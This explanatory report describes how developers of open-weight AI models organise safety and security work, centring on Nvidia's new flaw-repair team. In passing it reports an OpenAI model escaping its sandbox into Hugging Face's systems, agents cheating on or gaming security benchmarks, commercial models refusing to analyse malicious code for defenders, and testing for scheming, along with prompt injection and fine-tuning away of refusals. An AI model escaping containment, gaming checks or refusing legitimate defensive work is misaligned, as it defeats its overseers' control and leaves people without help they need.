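# How companies that release open-weight AI models organise their safety and security work

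## Open-weight models and the safety work they require

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The developers of the best-known AI services instead keep their models on computers they control, and outsiders send requests to them. Both kinds of developer employ people to make their models safe and secure. A company that runs its model as a service can correct a mistake the week after release, but one that has published its model can do little about the copies already downloaded. Its staff must therefore do most of their work before release, or build tools that other people may choose to use.

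### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and predicts what should come next. Engineers choose the form of the calculation, and training sets the numbers in it. These numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the model behaves. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion of them. Weights are stored as files, so even a model this large is easy to copy. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two desktop Mac computers can hold and run the whole model.

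Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are closed. A fully open-source model comes with its weights, its training code and a usable recipe for its training data. Such models are rare. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe, although it also describes a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. Some releases fall between these two types. The American start-up Reflection AI published the weights of its model Beam along with its recipes for the later stages of training (Deutscher, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, 2026).

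Everyday usage is looser than this. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* counts any model with downloadable weights as open source, a habit that Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, calls "imprecise but evocative shorthand". The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* distinguishes "open-weight" from "Open Source AI". The distinction matters less to safety staff than one might expect. Data and code help outsiders work out why a model behaves as it does, but the developer gives up control over the model by publishing the weights, whatever else it publishes.

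### The companies that publish weights

The table lists a recent open-weight model from each of the main companies that release them. The Chinese entries are based on Artificial Analysis. Most of the others are based on Amazon (2026), which classed its rivals as open or closed when it introduced its own model, Ergo, on 1 December.

| Company | Country | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
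| Tencent | China | Hy4 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash |
| StepFun | China | Step 5 Preview |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Reflection AI | United States | Beam |
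| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling 2 Small |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 |

Some companies publish one model and keep another closed. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. OpenAI sells access to closed models but released the open-weight gpt-oss family in August 2025. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for downloading weights, covered that release in *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). Staff at such a company may therefore prepare one model for a service they can monitor and another for public release.

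The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and counting back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, and 177 days for Ergo, the leading American one. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap to those models could be longer. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in computer attack and defence (cited in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin, 2026). An ability that closed developers now restrict with safety controls is therefore likely to appear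 fairly soon in an open-weight model without those controls.

### The controls that end on release

The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, ban accounts that misuse it, and filter its inputs and outputs. It can also change the model or withdraw it. Following a single request for harmful help helps show how these controls work together and what remains of them once the weights are public.

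Suppose an intruder wants to break into the network of a hospital that has not yet installed the fix for a known flaw in its remote-access software. The intruder asks an AI model for a program that exploits the flaw.

If an intruder asks a closed model for a program to attack a hospital's computers, the request reaches the developer's servers from an account. A guard model, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs, may block the request. Otherwise, the main model will probably refuse because of its post-training, which follows the main training run and shapes the model's behaviour, including what it declines to do. The intruder might then claim to be the hospital's own administrator. If that persuades the main model to answer, the guard model can still block the answer. If the intruder does get the program, the developer may still have a record of the exchange. Its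 staff can close the account, use the exchange in the next round of post-training and, in a bad enough case, take the model offline. None of these measures is reliable alone, and a banned user can open another account, but the intruder has to get past several of them, and failed attempts leave traces.

If the model is open-weight, the intruder can download it and run it on a private machine. The model may well refuse the first request, because the downloaded weights include what it learned in post-training. The intruder can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further, in this case on examples where it complies with harmful requests, or download a copy that somebody else has already fine-tuned this way. No guard model reads the next request, because the intruder has not installed one. The developer has no account to close and never learns of the request. Whether the intruder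 gets the program then depends on whether the model is capable of writing it.

A developer cannot see how people use copies of its model that run outside its own service, and it cannot ban the people using them. A licence still applies after publication. Meta, for example, released Muse Spark Open under one that restricts commercial use. Such a licence gives a company grounds to act against a business that breaks the terms, but it is little use against an anonymous criminal.

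Filtering is optional for the deployer of an open-weight model, meaning the organisation that runs it. A developer can publish a guard model that judges text against a written policy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard, but the deployer decides whether to use it.

The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version and take down the old one, but existing copies remain unchanged. Hedlin describes this as having no "kill switch". This matters in practice because there are so many copies and derivatives. People have built over 170,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's autumn survey of the field.

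Some control over how a model is used remains possible after its weights are released. Many people who use open-weight models never download them, but use a hosting company that runs the model for them. Meta named seven such services on the day it released Muse Spark Open. A host can keep logs, run filters and ban customers much as a closed developer can. But these controls are up to whoever runs the copy, so a person intent on misuse can choose a copy without them or make one.

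Thinking Machines, an American developer, runs a service called Tinker, on which customers fine-tune models that stay on the company's machines. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that this allows more misuse than a service that only answers requests. But the company can still monitor usage, maintain guardrails and revoke access. Customers can therefore alter a model without the company losing these powers, which it would lose if it handed over the weights.

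A closed developer's safeguards sometimes also block people with good reasons for their requests. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall writes that Hugging Face first turned to commercial American models to investigate, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Engineers call it over-refusal when a model declines a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one. Researchers disagree over whether open weights help attackers or defenders more, and one episode cannot settle that.

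### Four kinds of work under one name

Companies use "safety and security" for at least four kinds of work, which require different skills and may be done by different departments. An outsider cannot tell from a name such as Nvidia's AI Safety and Security Engineering team which kinds of work the team does.

#### Shaping and testing behaviour

Much safety work consists of deciding how a model should respond to people, training it to do so and checking the result. The training is mostly post-training. Meta gave Muse Spark Open an additional round of post-training for safety, citing the openness of its weights. The checking includes red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm. Thinking Machines, for instance, gave four outside organisations access to its Inkling models before release. Two of them were Scale AI, which looked for ways to make the models break Thinking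 Machines' own rules of conduct, and Handshake AI, which tested how the models dealt with vulnerable users, including people who raised suicide or eating disorders.

A typical task is to write pairs of similar-looking prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and count how often the model refuses the harmful one and answers the harmless one. The harmless prompts are needed because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. Thinking Machines ran such a test in 17 languages, with text, images and sound.

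Training an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests is still useful even though fine-tuning easily strips the refusals out, presumably because most users never try to remove them. Somebody in distress who talks to a chatbot late at night gets the model as the deployer installed it, so good behaviour in the published version protects that person whatever an attacker does to another copy.

#### Assessing catastrophic risks

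In safety work, the concern is whether a model could seriously help someone cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, or might itself act against the people in charge of it. Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, a set of rules that names the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The typical task is to measure a new model against one of the framework's thresholds.

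OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, reports the company's conclusion that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards, which it could do because Astra is closed. If the AI Security Institute's estimated lag of four to seven months held for this ability too, an open-weight model would reach the same level between January and April 2027. That is a rough guide at best, since a general estimate is of little use for predicting when a particular model will arrive.

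A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to consider what the model can do without its safeguards. Thinking Machines does not regard refusals as lasting protection for an open-weight model, so its staff fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and tested their chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber abilities. This is a worst-case fine-tuning test, used to estimate what a capable attacker could get from the model. The altered versions performed about as well as open-weight models already available, so the company concluded that releasing Inkling would probably add no material risk. Specialists call this added risk "marginal risk".

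#### Protecting AI systems from attack

This work is closer to ordinary computer security, except that it protects an AI system. It includes guarding the weights of a model the company intends to publish until release day. If someone steals them earlier, the company can no longer decide whether and when to release the model, and the theft may happen before anyone has tested what the model can do. After publication, that model's weights no longer need protection from theft, although a company like Meta has other models that it wants to keep private.

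The rest of the work largely concerns agents. An agent is a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, permissions and a way to act. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from the harness, because a model that can open files and run code can do far more than answer a dangerous question. The harness also creates a new way to attack the model, by planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, concluded that "safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model".

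A typical task is to decide which files and network addresses a coding agent may reach, confine the agent to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and then test the sandbox by trying to break out of it. OpenAI's experimental model broke out of its sandbox on its own. With open-weight models, much of this work falls to the deployer, who often chooses or builds the harness and sets the permissions. The developer can supply a well-designed harness but cannot make anyone use it.

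#### Using AI to repair ordinary software

The last kind of work uses models to find and fix flaws in other software, such as browsers, operating systems and hospital remote-access programs. It has little to do with whether the AI itself is safe. Typically, a model searches code for a flaw, confirms that it is real and writes a patch. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to do this.

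AI models have become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits for them without human guidance. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so they could prepare their defences before the public got the model.

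Finding a software flaw to repair it takes nearly the same skill as finding one to break in. A rise in a model's cyber score can therefore be a warning to people who assess catastrophic risks and good news to people who sell software repair. Thinking Machines complains that researchers often treat such scores as one more benchmark to improve, and that some celebrate the gains. Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, after three weeks of extra training had raised the model's results in coding and cyber defence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Anyone who downloads the model also gets those improvements, and the developer cannot control whether they are used for attack or defence.

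## Nvidia's AI Safety and Security Engineering team

In late July 2026 Nvidia, the American chipmaker that also publishes the Nemotron open-weight models, advertised for staff to start a team called AI Safety and Security Engineering. According to the advertisements, the team will build AI tools that find, confirm and repair flaws in ordinary software. The press reported that the team would also vet AI agents before deployment, but this does not appear in any of the team's advertisements.

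### The posts

The most senior post is for a "founding technical leader". According to Nvidia's *Distinguished Engineer, AI Safety and Security Engineering* (2026), this person will design the harness for the team's agents, set engineering standards, guide the technical roadmap and mentor the first engineers. Nvidia requires at least 18 years of designing and building complex systems, but lists security experience only as an advantage. These requirements suit the post because the harness is itself a complex system, which runs many agents on many programs and lets people repeat every run, and because Nvidia leaves much of the security judgement to another post.

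Nvidia's job advert *Senior Manager, AI Safety and Security Engineering* is for a manager who will hire and lead the team and deliver the roadmap. Nvidia tells applicants that results "earn trust through internal review, not bold claims".

Nvidia's *Security Research Engineer, AI Safety and Security Engineering* provides the specialist security knowledge. This engineer decides what counts as a confirmed flaw or a correct, safe fix. Applicants need hands-on experience in vulnerability research, program analysis, secure development or fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of malformed input to see whether it breaks).

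The fourth post is *Evaluation and ML Systems Engineer, AI Safety and Security Engineering*. This engineer chooses the metrics and baselines, writes the test protocols, and builds the systems that link each result to the run that produced it.

Press reports counted these four posts but missed a fifth, Nvidia's *Harness and Platform Engineer, AI Safety and Security Engineering*. This engineer would build and maintain the harness, starting from the company's existing NeMo agent tools.

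| Post | Minimum experience | Security experience | Base salary in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguished engineer | 18 years building complex systems | An advantage | $320,000–488,750 |
| Senior manager | 12 years in software engineering, including 5 managing teams | An advantage | $272,000–431,250 |
| Security research engineer | 5 years in security research or software engineering | Required | $152,000–241,500 |
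| Evaluation engineer | 5 years in machine learning engineering or evaluation | An advantage | $152,000–241,500 |
| Harness and platform engineer | 5 years in software engineering | An advantage | $152,000–241,500 |

Nvidia does not ask for experience in training models to refuse harmful requests, or in testing them for dangerous abilities, in any of the five job listings.

All five advertisements include a statement of belief in open weights, which is unusual for a job advertisement. Nvidia tells would-be managers that America's lead in AI, and its cybersecurity, depend on open-weight models, and that people will come to trust AI if many of them can take part in it and examine it, not if there is "a single point of control". Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that share open security tools, on 27 July, the day before the date on the distinguished engineer's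 advertisement. However, Nvidia does not promise that the team will use open-weight models or publish what it builds, and it describes the security researcher's targets as internal to the company.

### Find, Validate, and Patch

Nvidia calls the team's programme "Find, Validate, and Patch". In the advertisements, it explains the aims of each step but gives little detail about how the steps work. Public benchmarks for the same task show how such a process can work.

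Suppose an Nvidia program opens image files. Each file begins with the image's width and height, and the program sets aside enough memory for an image of that size. It then copies in every pixel the file contains, even if there are too many to fit. The extra pixels overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker could send a specially made file to crash the program, or perhaps take control of it.

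#### Find

The agent reads the program's code, finds no check that the number of pixels fits the space available, and reports a possible flaw. Nvidia leaves the choice of metrics to the evaluation engineer, but the obvious test is to run the agent on old versions of programs whose flaws are known. The engineer can then measure how many flaws the agent finds, how many of its reports are false and how much each run costs.

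In the tests for *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), published in June, agents had more trouble finding flaws than fixing them. By November, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, even open-weight models had reached expert level at finding and confirming flaws, while publicly available models were still a grade lower at repairing them. The comparison is rough, because the two works use different scales and the June tests used older models, but it fits the emphasis of Nvidia's programme. Nvidia writes that "finding a bug is only the beginning", and has its security researcher confirm and fix flaws.

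#### Validate

A reported flaw may not exist, or may be in code that no attacker can reach. If another part of the image program rejects oversized files before they reach the faulty code, the report is correct but not urgent. Nvidia wants the security researcher to develop methods that confirm a flaw is "real and reachable". The usual evidence is a working demonstration, in this case an image file that crashes the program.

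At this step the evaluation engineer can measure how often the process confirms false reports and how often it rejects real flaws. Confirmed false reports waste the time of the engineers responsible for fixes. Rejected real flaws are harder to notice because nobody looks at a report after it has been dismissed.

The closest published Nvidia work is *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which describes a framework for building agents. Nvidia's researchers tested it on CyberGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to find a flaw in code and write an input that reliably triggers it. They also searched the agent's action logs for signs of cheating. For example, an agent with internet access might look up a known flaw instead of finding it, which would make its score a poor measure of its ability to find new ones.

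#### Patch

The agent now proposes a repair, such as a line of code that compares the two sizes before copying. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes how recent benchmarks judge a repair automatically. The source code must still build into a working program, and the demonstration must no longer trigger the flaw. Some benchmarks also run the project's own tests to check that the program still does its job.

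These checks catch many bad repairs, but not all. If the agent stopped the crash by making the program refuse all images, the project's tests would fail. If it made the program refuse only very large images, the demonstration file would no longer cause a crash, and the tests would pass unless one of them used a large image, but the program would not work for customers with large images. The agent might also check an image's width but forget its height, which would leave the program open to a slightly different file. This is presumably why Nvidia wants repairs to survive "strict revalidation", in which someone tries to break the repaired program again.

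*CyberGym-E2E* shows another way a score can mislead. Many agents found and fixed a different flaw from the one causing the crash the benchmark was built around. Their repairs were useful and passed the tests, but did not stop that crash. An evaluation engineer therefore has to record which flaw each repair removed, as well as whether the tests passed.

*PatchBench* (2026) warns that language models memorise security patches. A model that saw the published repair for an old flaw during training can reproduce that repair without being able to fix a new flaw. Nvidia's internal targets should help reduce this problem, since a model is less likely to have seen repairs to code that Nvidia has never published.

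After the automatic checks, people review the work. For independent security reviews, the security researcher documents the reasoning behind the team's methods. Nvidia does not say in the advertisements who carries out these reviews or who decides to include a fix in a product.

It is unclear whether the agents will run on open-weight models, but they probably could, at least for repairs. *SoK* cites a benchmark of real flaws on which the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80 per cent, compared with 81 to 84 per cent for two closed OpenAI models. Open-weight models were about eight months behind closed ones across twelve security benchmarks. Nvidia's researchers used closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic in at least some of their tests for *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*.

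### The claim that the team will vet AI agents

In August, The Next Web's *Nvidia is building an AI safety team* reported that the new staff would "vet AI agents before deployment" and build tools that patch software. dev.ua's *Nvidia creates new AI security team, betting on open models* gives much the same account. Both articles rely on a Business Insider report, so they do not confirm each other. Nvidia did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

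None of the five advertisements lists the first of these duties, vetting agents. The closest is the advertisement for the distinguished engineer, in which Nvidia writes that the roadmap will dictate how it "designs, tests, and validates its safety-critical AI systems". That could include vetting agents, but none of the listed duties mentions it. The evaluation engineer measures how well the programme's own tools work, so in a narrow sense the team will vet one agent, the one it builds to repair software. It has no stated responsibility for agents that other Nvidia teams or customers want to deploy.

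A different Nvidia job fits the press description much better. The *Senior AI Security Researcher* would work on how AI systems and agents are "tested, attacked, defended, and safely deployed". Nvidia had advertised this job before it announced the new team, and was advertising it again in August with pay of $224,000 to $431,250. Reporters may have confused the two sets of advertisements, though Business Insider could also have seen a version with different wording.

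The team's work therefore counts as using AI to repair ordinary software. It may also help protect AI systems, because Nvidia's internal software presumably includes programs that models run on. The advertisements include nothing about how Nemotron behaves or whether it could help someone cause a catastrophe.

### Who has a say over Nemotron releases

Nvidia gives none of the five posts a role in deciding whether to release a model. The timing also suggests that releases do not depend on the team. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) gives a release date of 11 August, two weeks after the company advertised for the team's founding members.

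On 2 September, Nvidia advertised a separate post that does deal with releases. *Senior Technical Program Manager* (2026) describes a manager who runs safety planning for Nemotron, including the criteria a model must meet to be ready for release. The manager sets up the process for rating how serious a safety finding is and whether it affects the release, escalates unresolved risks, and makes sure that approvals, exceptions and decisions to accept a risk are recorded before release. Nvidia also values candidates who can make "clear release recommendations" to its leadership. These duties give the manager influence, since a badly documented risk is easy to ignore, but not necessarily the power to stop a release.

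According to *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia scores each product from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its abilities and how independently it acts, and the highest of the three sets the product's level. At level 5, an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, must approve a detailed risk assessment. At level 4, the leader of the business unit gives approval. At lower levels, the engineering teams document their results, with periodic review at level 3.

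This leaves unclear who would approve a Nemotron model. A model with a "wide variety of distinct capabilities" is at level 4, and one with a wide variety of "undefined" capabilities is at level 5. A general-purpose language model could arguably fit either description, so whether a committee or a manager approves it could depend on which adjective is applied, and the manager's unit may want the model released. Simkin and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that Nvidia was not then developing frontier models, which they define as models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models.

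### Nvidia's other safety and security groups

Nvidia already had many people working on safety and security before it advertised for the new team. Its AI red team assesses the company's own machine learning systems and consists of data scientists and offensive security specialists, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. The posts collected under Nvidia's *AI Red Team* include work from October 2025 on how attackers can exploit AI coding tools. The red team protects AI systems from attack, and its work is much closer to vetting agents than the new team's is.

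Nvidia has separate staff for content safety. It is advertising for a *Machine Learning Engineer, AI Safety*, with the post open until at least the end of August 2026. The engineer will build data and models used to train and test Nvidia's language models for content safety, fairness and robustness. Relevant experience includes work on harassment and on sexual or violent material. The salary starts at $124,000, which is lower than the starting salary for any post on the new team.

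Product security is spread more widely across the company. Nvidia has security engineers who work with product teams from early design to release and review code, cloud systems and the outside software a product depends on. Some divisions also have their own specialists, and in June the networking division's product security team was looking for an AI red teamer. The infrastructure security group for DGX Cloud, Nvidia's cloud service, tells applicants that it works "with influence rather than authority" across other teams. Staff in the Office of the Chief Security Officer build agents to help with certification, risk and compliance, according to Nvidia's *AI Automation Engineer, Security* (2026).

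The new team overlaps most with the groups that look for flaws in Nvidia's products. Nvidia's *Offensive Security Researcher* already combines finding hardware and software flaws with building tools to automate the search. Nvidia's *Senior Offensive Security Engineer, Automotive* describes a similar group in the automotive division, which finds flaws in low-level software and then builds tools to find more of them at scale. Nvidia had also built an AI agent that checks software packages for vulnerabilities and passes its conclusions to a human analyst. The new team seems to add the later steps of confirming the flaws an agent finds and producing repairs that people can trust. Nvidia says in the advertisements that the team will work with "security partners", but not how they will divide the work. For instance, if the automotive group finds a flaw in a car's operating system, either team might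 have to repair it.

### The team since August 2026

Nvidia does not appear to have announced any hires for the team or said which part of the company it reports to. It was still recruiting for at least one post in October. In July, Nvidia had set 30 July as the earliest closing date for the harness and platform engineer post and offered one pay level. By October, it had moved that date to 24 October and added a more senior level at $184,000 to $287,500. The company may have had trouble filling the post or wanted to hire more than one person.

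Nvidia has published a good deal about AI security since the summer, but has not credited any of it to the team by name. *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (ABC News, 2026) covers a platform that the company released on 28 September. The articles listed on Nvidia's *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity* page up to 21 October deal with products such as OpenShell, which restricts the files and network addresses an agent can reach, and Sentry, which monitors agents while they run. Both are meant to keep agents under control, whereas the advertised team uses agents to repair software. By December Nvidia also had a web page for "AI Security Research", which offered methods to help security teams "validate findings". That sounds like the second step of the team's programme, but the link is a guess.

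Nvidia's silence is weak evidence that the team has done nothing. Four months is a short time to hire a team and build a working system. Because the targets are internal, Nvidia could already be shipping the team's repairs in ordinary software updates without disclosing who or what wrote them.

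## Where safety staff sit in American and European companies

Nvidia's safety and security staff work in many separate departments, while Meta and OpenAI each have a central safety organisation that works on both open and closed models. Reflection AI, a much smaller company, advertised for one person to lead its safety work. Thinking Machines has its own safety staff but relied on outside organisations for much of the testing of its Inkling models. Meta also uses outside testers. These arrangements differ in who hears about a serious problem shortly before release and who can act on it.

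### Central safety groups

#### Meta

Meta Superintelligence Labs builds Meta's most advanced models and also employs the people who test them. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, lists two teams as its authors, the division's "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and the AI Security Team. Preparedness here means assessing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend. Because Meta signs its safety reports with team names, readers cannot tell how many people did the work.

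The April report is about the original Muse Spark, a closed model that people could use only through Meta's own products. It is more than 150 pages long and gives a fair picture of what the staff do. The staff tested the model's knowledge of chemistry and biology, its ability to attack computers, and the risk of "loss of control", in which people can no longer reliably test, monitor or direct an AI system. They also tried to talk the model into breaking Meta's content rules, counted the harmless requests it refused, and checked whether it flattered users or lied under pressure. They started well before the model was finished, testing intermediate versions at regular intervals during training.

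Meta applies the same standards to open and closed models, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Staff can therefore reuse much, but not all, of their work testing a closed model if the company later publishes the weights. Meta relied partly on monitoring users over time to reduce the risk that Muse Spark would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, but it cannot monitor the use of downloaded copies. Staff also did not test for malicious fine-tuning, because they assumed users would not have the weights. That assumption no longer held in October, when Meta released Muse Spark Open. Meta wrote at the time that the model had met its thresholds for release and that a full evaluation report would follow.

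Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a Director of Alignment and Risk runs the risk assessments and is responsible for the public reports. The director answers to the Chief AI Officer, who must provide enough staff, money and computing power for the work. Together they decide how risky a model is. For Muse Spark, they consulted the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams.

Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs (*Alexandr Wang*, a profile on Meta's website). After a reorganisation in August 2025, he also led TBD Lab, the division's unit for developing language models (Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*), though Meta may have changed this since.

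Wang can therefore order developers to fix a problem that safety staff find, without negotiating with another division. But Wang also has to deliver models that can compete with OpenAI's and Google's, and the person who assesses the danger of those models works under Wang.

Meta also has some company-wide checks. New launches go through a mandatory risk review, an internal governance department periodically examines how teams manage risk, and the board of directors oversees product and regulatory compliance. The launch review comes closest to a second approval because it has to show that risks are sufficiently reduced. Meta describes the launch review without saying who conducts it or whether they could overrule Wang.

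The board may get a larger role. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed involving an independent board in AI safety governance, according to Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), a Chinese article on his essay. In September Meta, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to internal risk reviews, outside audits and board-level oversight. Meta assessed Muse Spark Open under a framework with a new name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the company may already have changed some of the duties described above.

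Some of Meta's safety specialists worked outside this chain of command. In June 2026 Meta hired three founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that made tools for red-teaming and filtering companies' AI systems. According to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026), two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the third, Sanmi Koyejo, was to report to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR, Meta's long-standing research lab.

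#### OpenAI

OpenAI groups several safety teams under the name Safety Systems. One of them is the Preparedness team, which is hiring through the job posting *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*. The team measures what models can do and predicts what they will be able to do next. It also tries to make sure that safeguards and security measures will be ready in time for extreme threats. It maintains OpenAI's frontier safety framework, sets targets for safeguards, and works with other staff to meet them.

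OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* role is on a team that works on models much earlier, before post-training. Its researchers look for unsafe behaviour when it first emerges, select training data to reduce later risks, and design models whose abilities are easier to control. This could be especially useful for open-weight models, because a deployer can leave out a guard model, whereas knowledge that a model never acquired is missing from every copy until somebody trains it in. However, OpenAI does not mention open weights in either advertisement, and the team's stated purpose applies equally to closed models.

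Both posts pay $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity. For the Preparedness post, OpenAI looks for at least two years in AI safety and four in research engineering. Nvidia did not ask for comparable AI safety experience when hiring for its AI Safety and Security Engineering team.

OpenAI's central staff also worked on its open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI published the models in August 2025 with a model card (a document describing a model and its tests). According to the card, researchers fine-tuned the larger model to bring out dangerous abilities, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. Thinking Machines credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of test. The central group clearly helped because OpenAI could attack its open model using the staff and training systems it already had for its closed ones.

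In the advertisements, OpenAI gives no head count for either team and does not offer either researcher the power to delay a release. The Preparedness team's influence comes from maintaining the framework. If the team sets a demanding target for safeguards, other departments have to meet it or explain why they have not.

### One safety lead at a small company

Reflection AI advertised in January 2026 for a "Member of Technical Staff – Safety Lead". Member of technical staff is a common title for researchers and engineers at AI companies and does not imply a management post. Reflection AI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) describes a job that Meta or OpenAI would divide among several teams. The lead runs the red-teaming, builds automated safety tests, and researches new ways of getting round a model's refusals. The lead also works with the alignment team to turn the findings into safeguards.

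Reflection's lead must also check that every release meets the company's risk thresholds. The company calls the post a "critical gatekeeper for our open weight releases" and wants someone willing to make "high-stakes decisions regarding model release and safety thresholds". This is more authority than Nvidia describes for its Nemotron programme manager, whom it expects to make recommendations.

How much power the lead has in practice depends on facts missing from the advertisement. Reflection does not say who the lead reports to, who sets the thresholds, or whether the chief executive can overrule the lead. A lead who answers to the head of model training would find it harder to delay a model's release than one who answers to the board. Reflection also does not say whether the lead will have any staff. It promises a "small talent-dense team", but that seems to describe the whole company.

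A small company has good reasons to combine these tasks. A lead who ran a failed test can explain it to the alignment team the same afternoon, without first writing a report for another department. But the lead must also judge whether safeguards they helped design work, probably using tests they built themselves. If those tests don't detect a danger, it is not obvious who else would. A larger company can assign someone who did not help design the safeguards to check them.

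### Testing by outside organisations

Four outside organisations tested Thinking Machines' Inkling models before release. Scale AI and Handshake AI covered misuse and vulnerable users. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber abilities. Apollo Research looked for sabotage, signs that the models could tell when they were being tested, and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers do not share.

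Few small companies can afford permanent specialists in weapons, eating disorders and AI deception, especially if they need those specialists mainly before a release. An outside organisation can spread the cost over several clients. It also sees models from several developers, so it has a better idea of what is unusual.

Thinking Machines still did a good deal of testing itself. Its staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. They tested how the models responded to harmful requests, including when the models could use tools. They also ran the worst-case fine-tuning test, which a company may prefer to keep in-house because the altered model is itself a hazard.

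Thinking Machines describes the four testers as independent, and none of them is part of the company, but they work in a small industry. Apollo also tested Muse Spark for Meta, and Wang founded and led Scale AI before joining Meta. Testers who want more work from a developer have a reason to avoid embarrassing it, though they also have a reputation to protect. None of this shows that the Inkling tests were biased.

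Thinking Machines made the decision using evidence from outside testers. It attributes its conclusion about Inkling's marginal risk only to "we", without naming a responsible person or committee. It says its safety team is hiring but does not give the team's size. The company plans to publish a more detailed framework, including "stop conditions", which would presumably set out what findings should halt a release.

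### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Mistral and Ai2

Google DeepMind has people outside the development team run some of the safety tests on its open-weight Gemma models before release, according to the 2025 model card for Gemma 3. These testers share general findings with the developers but withhold the test prompts so that nobody can train the model to pass them. They report the results to an internal Responsibility and Safety Council, which considers them as part of the release review. The council gives the testers an audience outside the team that built the model, an advantage that Reflection's safety lead may not have.

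Microsoft used a similar division of labour for its small Phi-3 models. Its 2024 technical report describes how a separate red team repeatedly attacked the model during post-training. Between attacks, the post-training staff used the red team's findings to create more training data. This gives the red team a strong influence on how the model behaves, whether or not it has a say over the release date.

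Mistral, the main European company in this group, signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires companies to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level of the organisation. It separates the people who manage a risk from those who oversee the work and those who check that it is done properly. Signing the code commits Mistral to this arrangement, but outsiders cannot learn from the signature which of its staff do each job.

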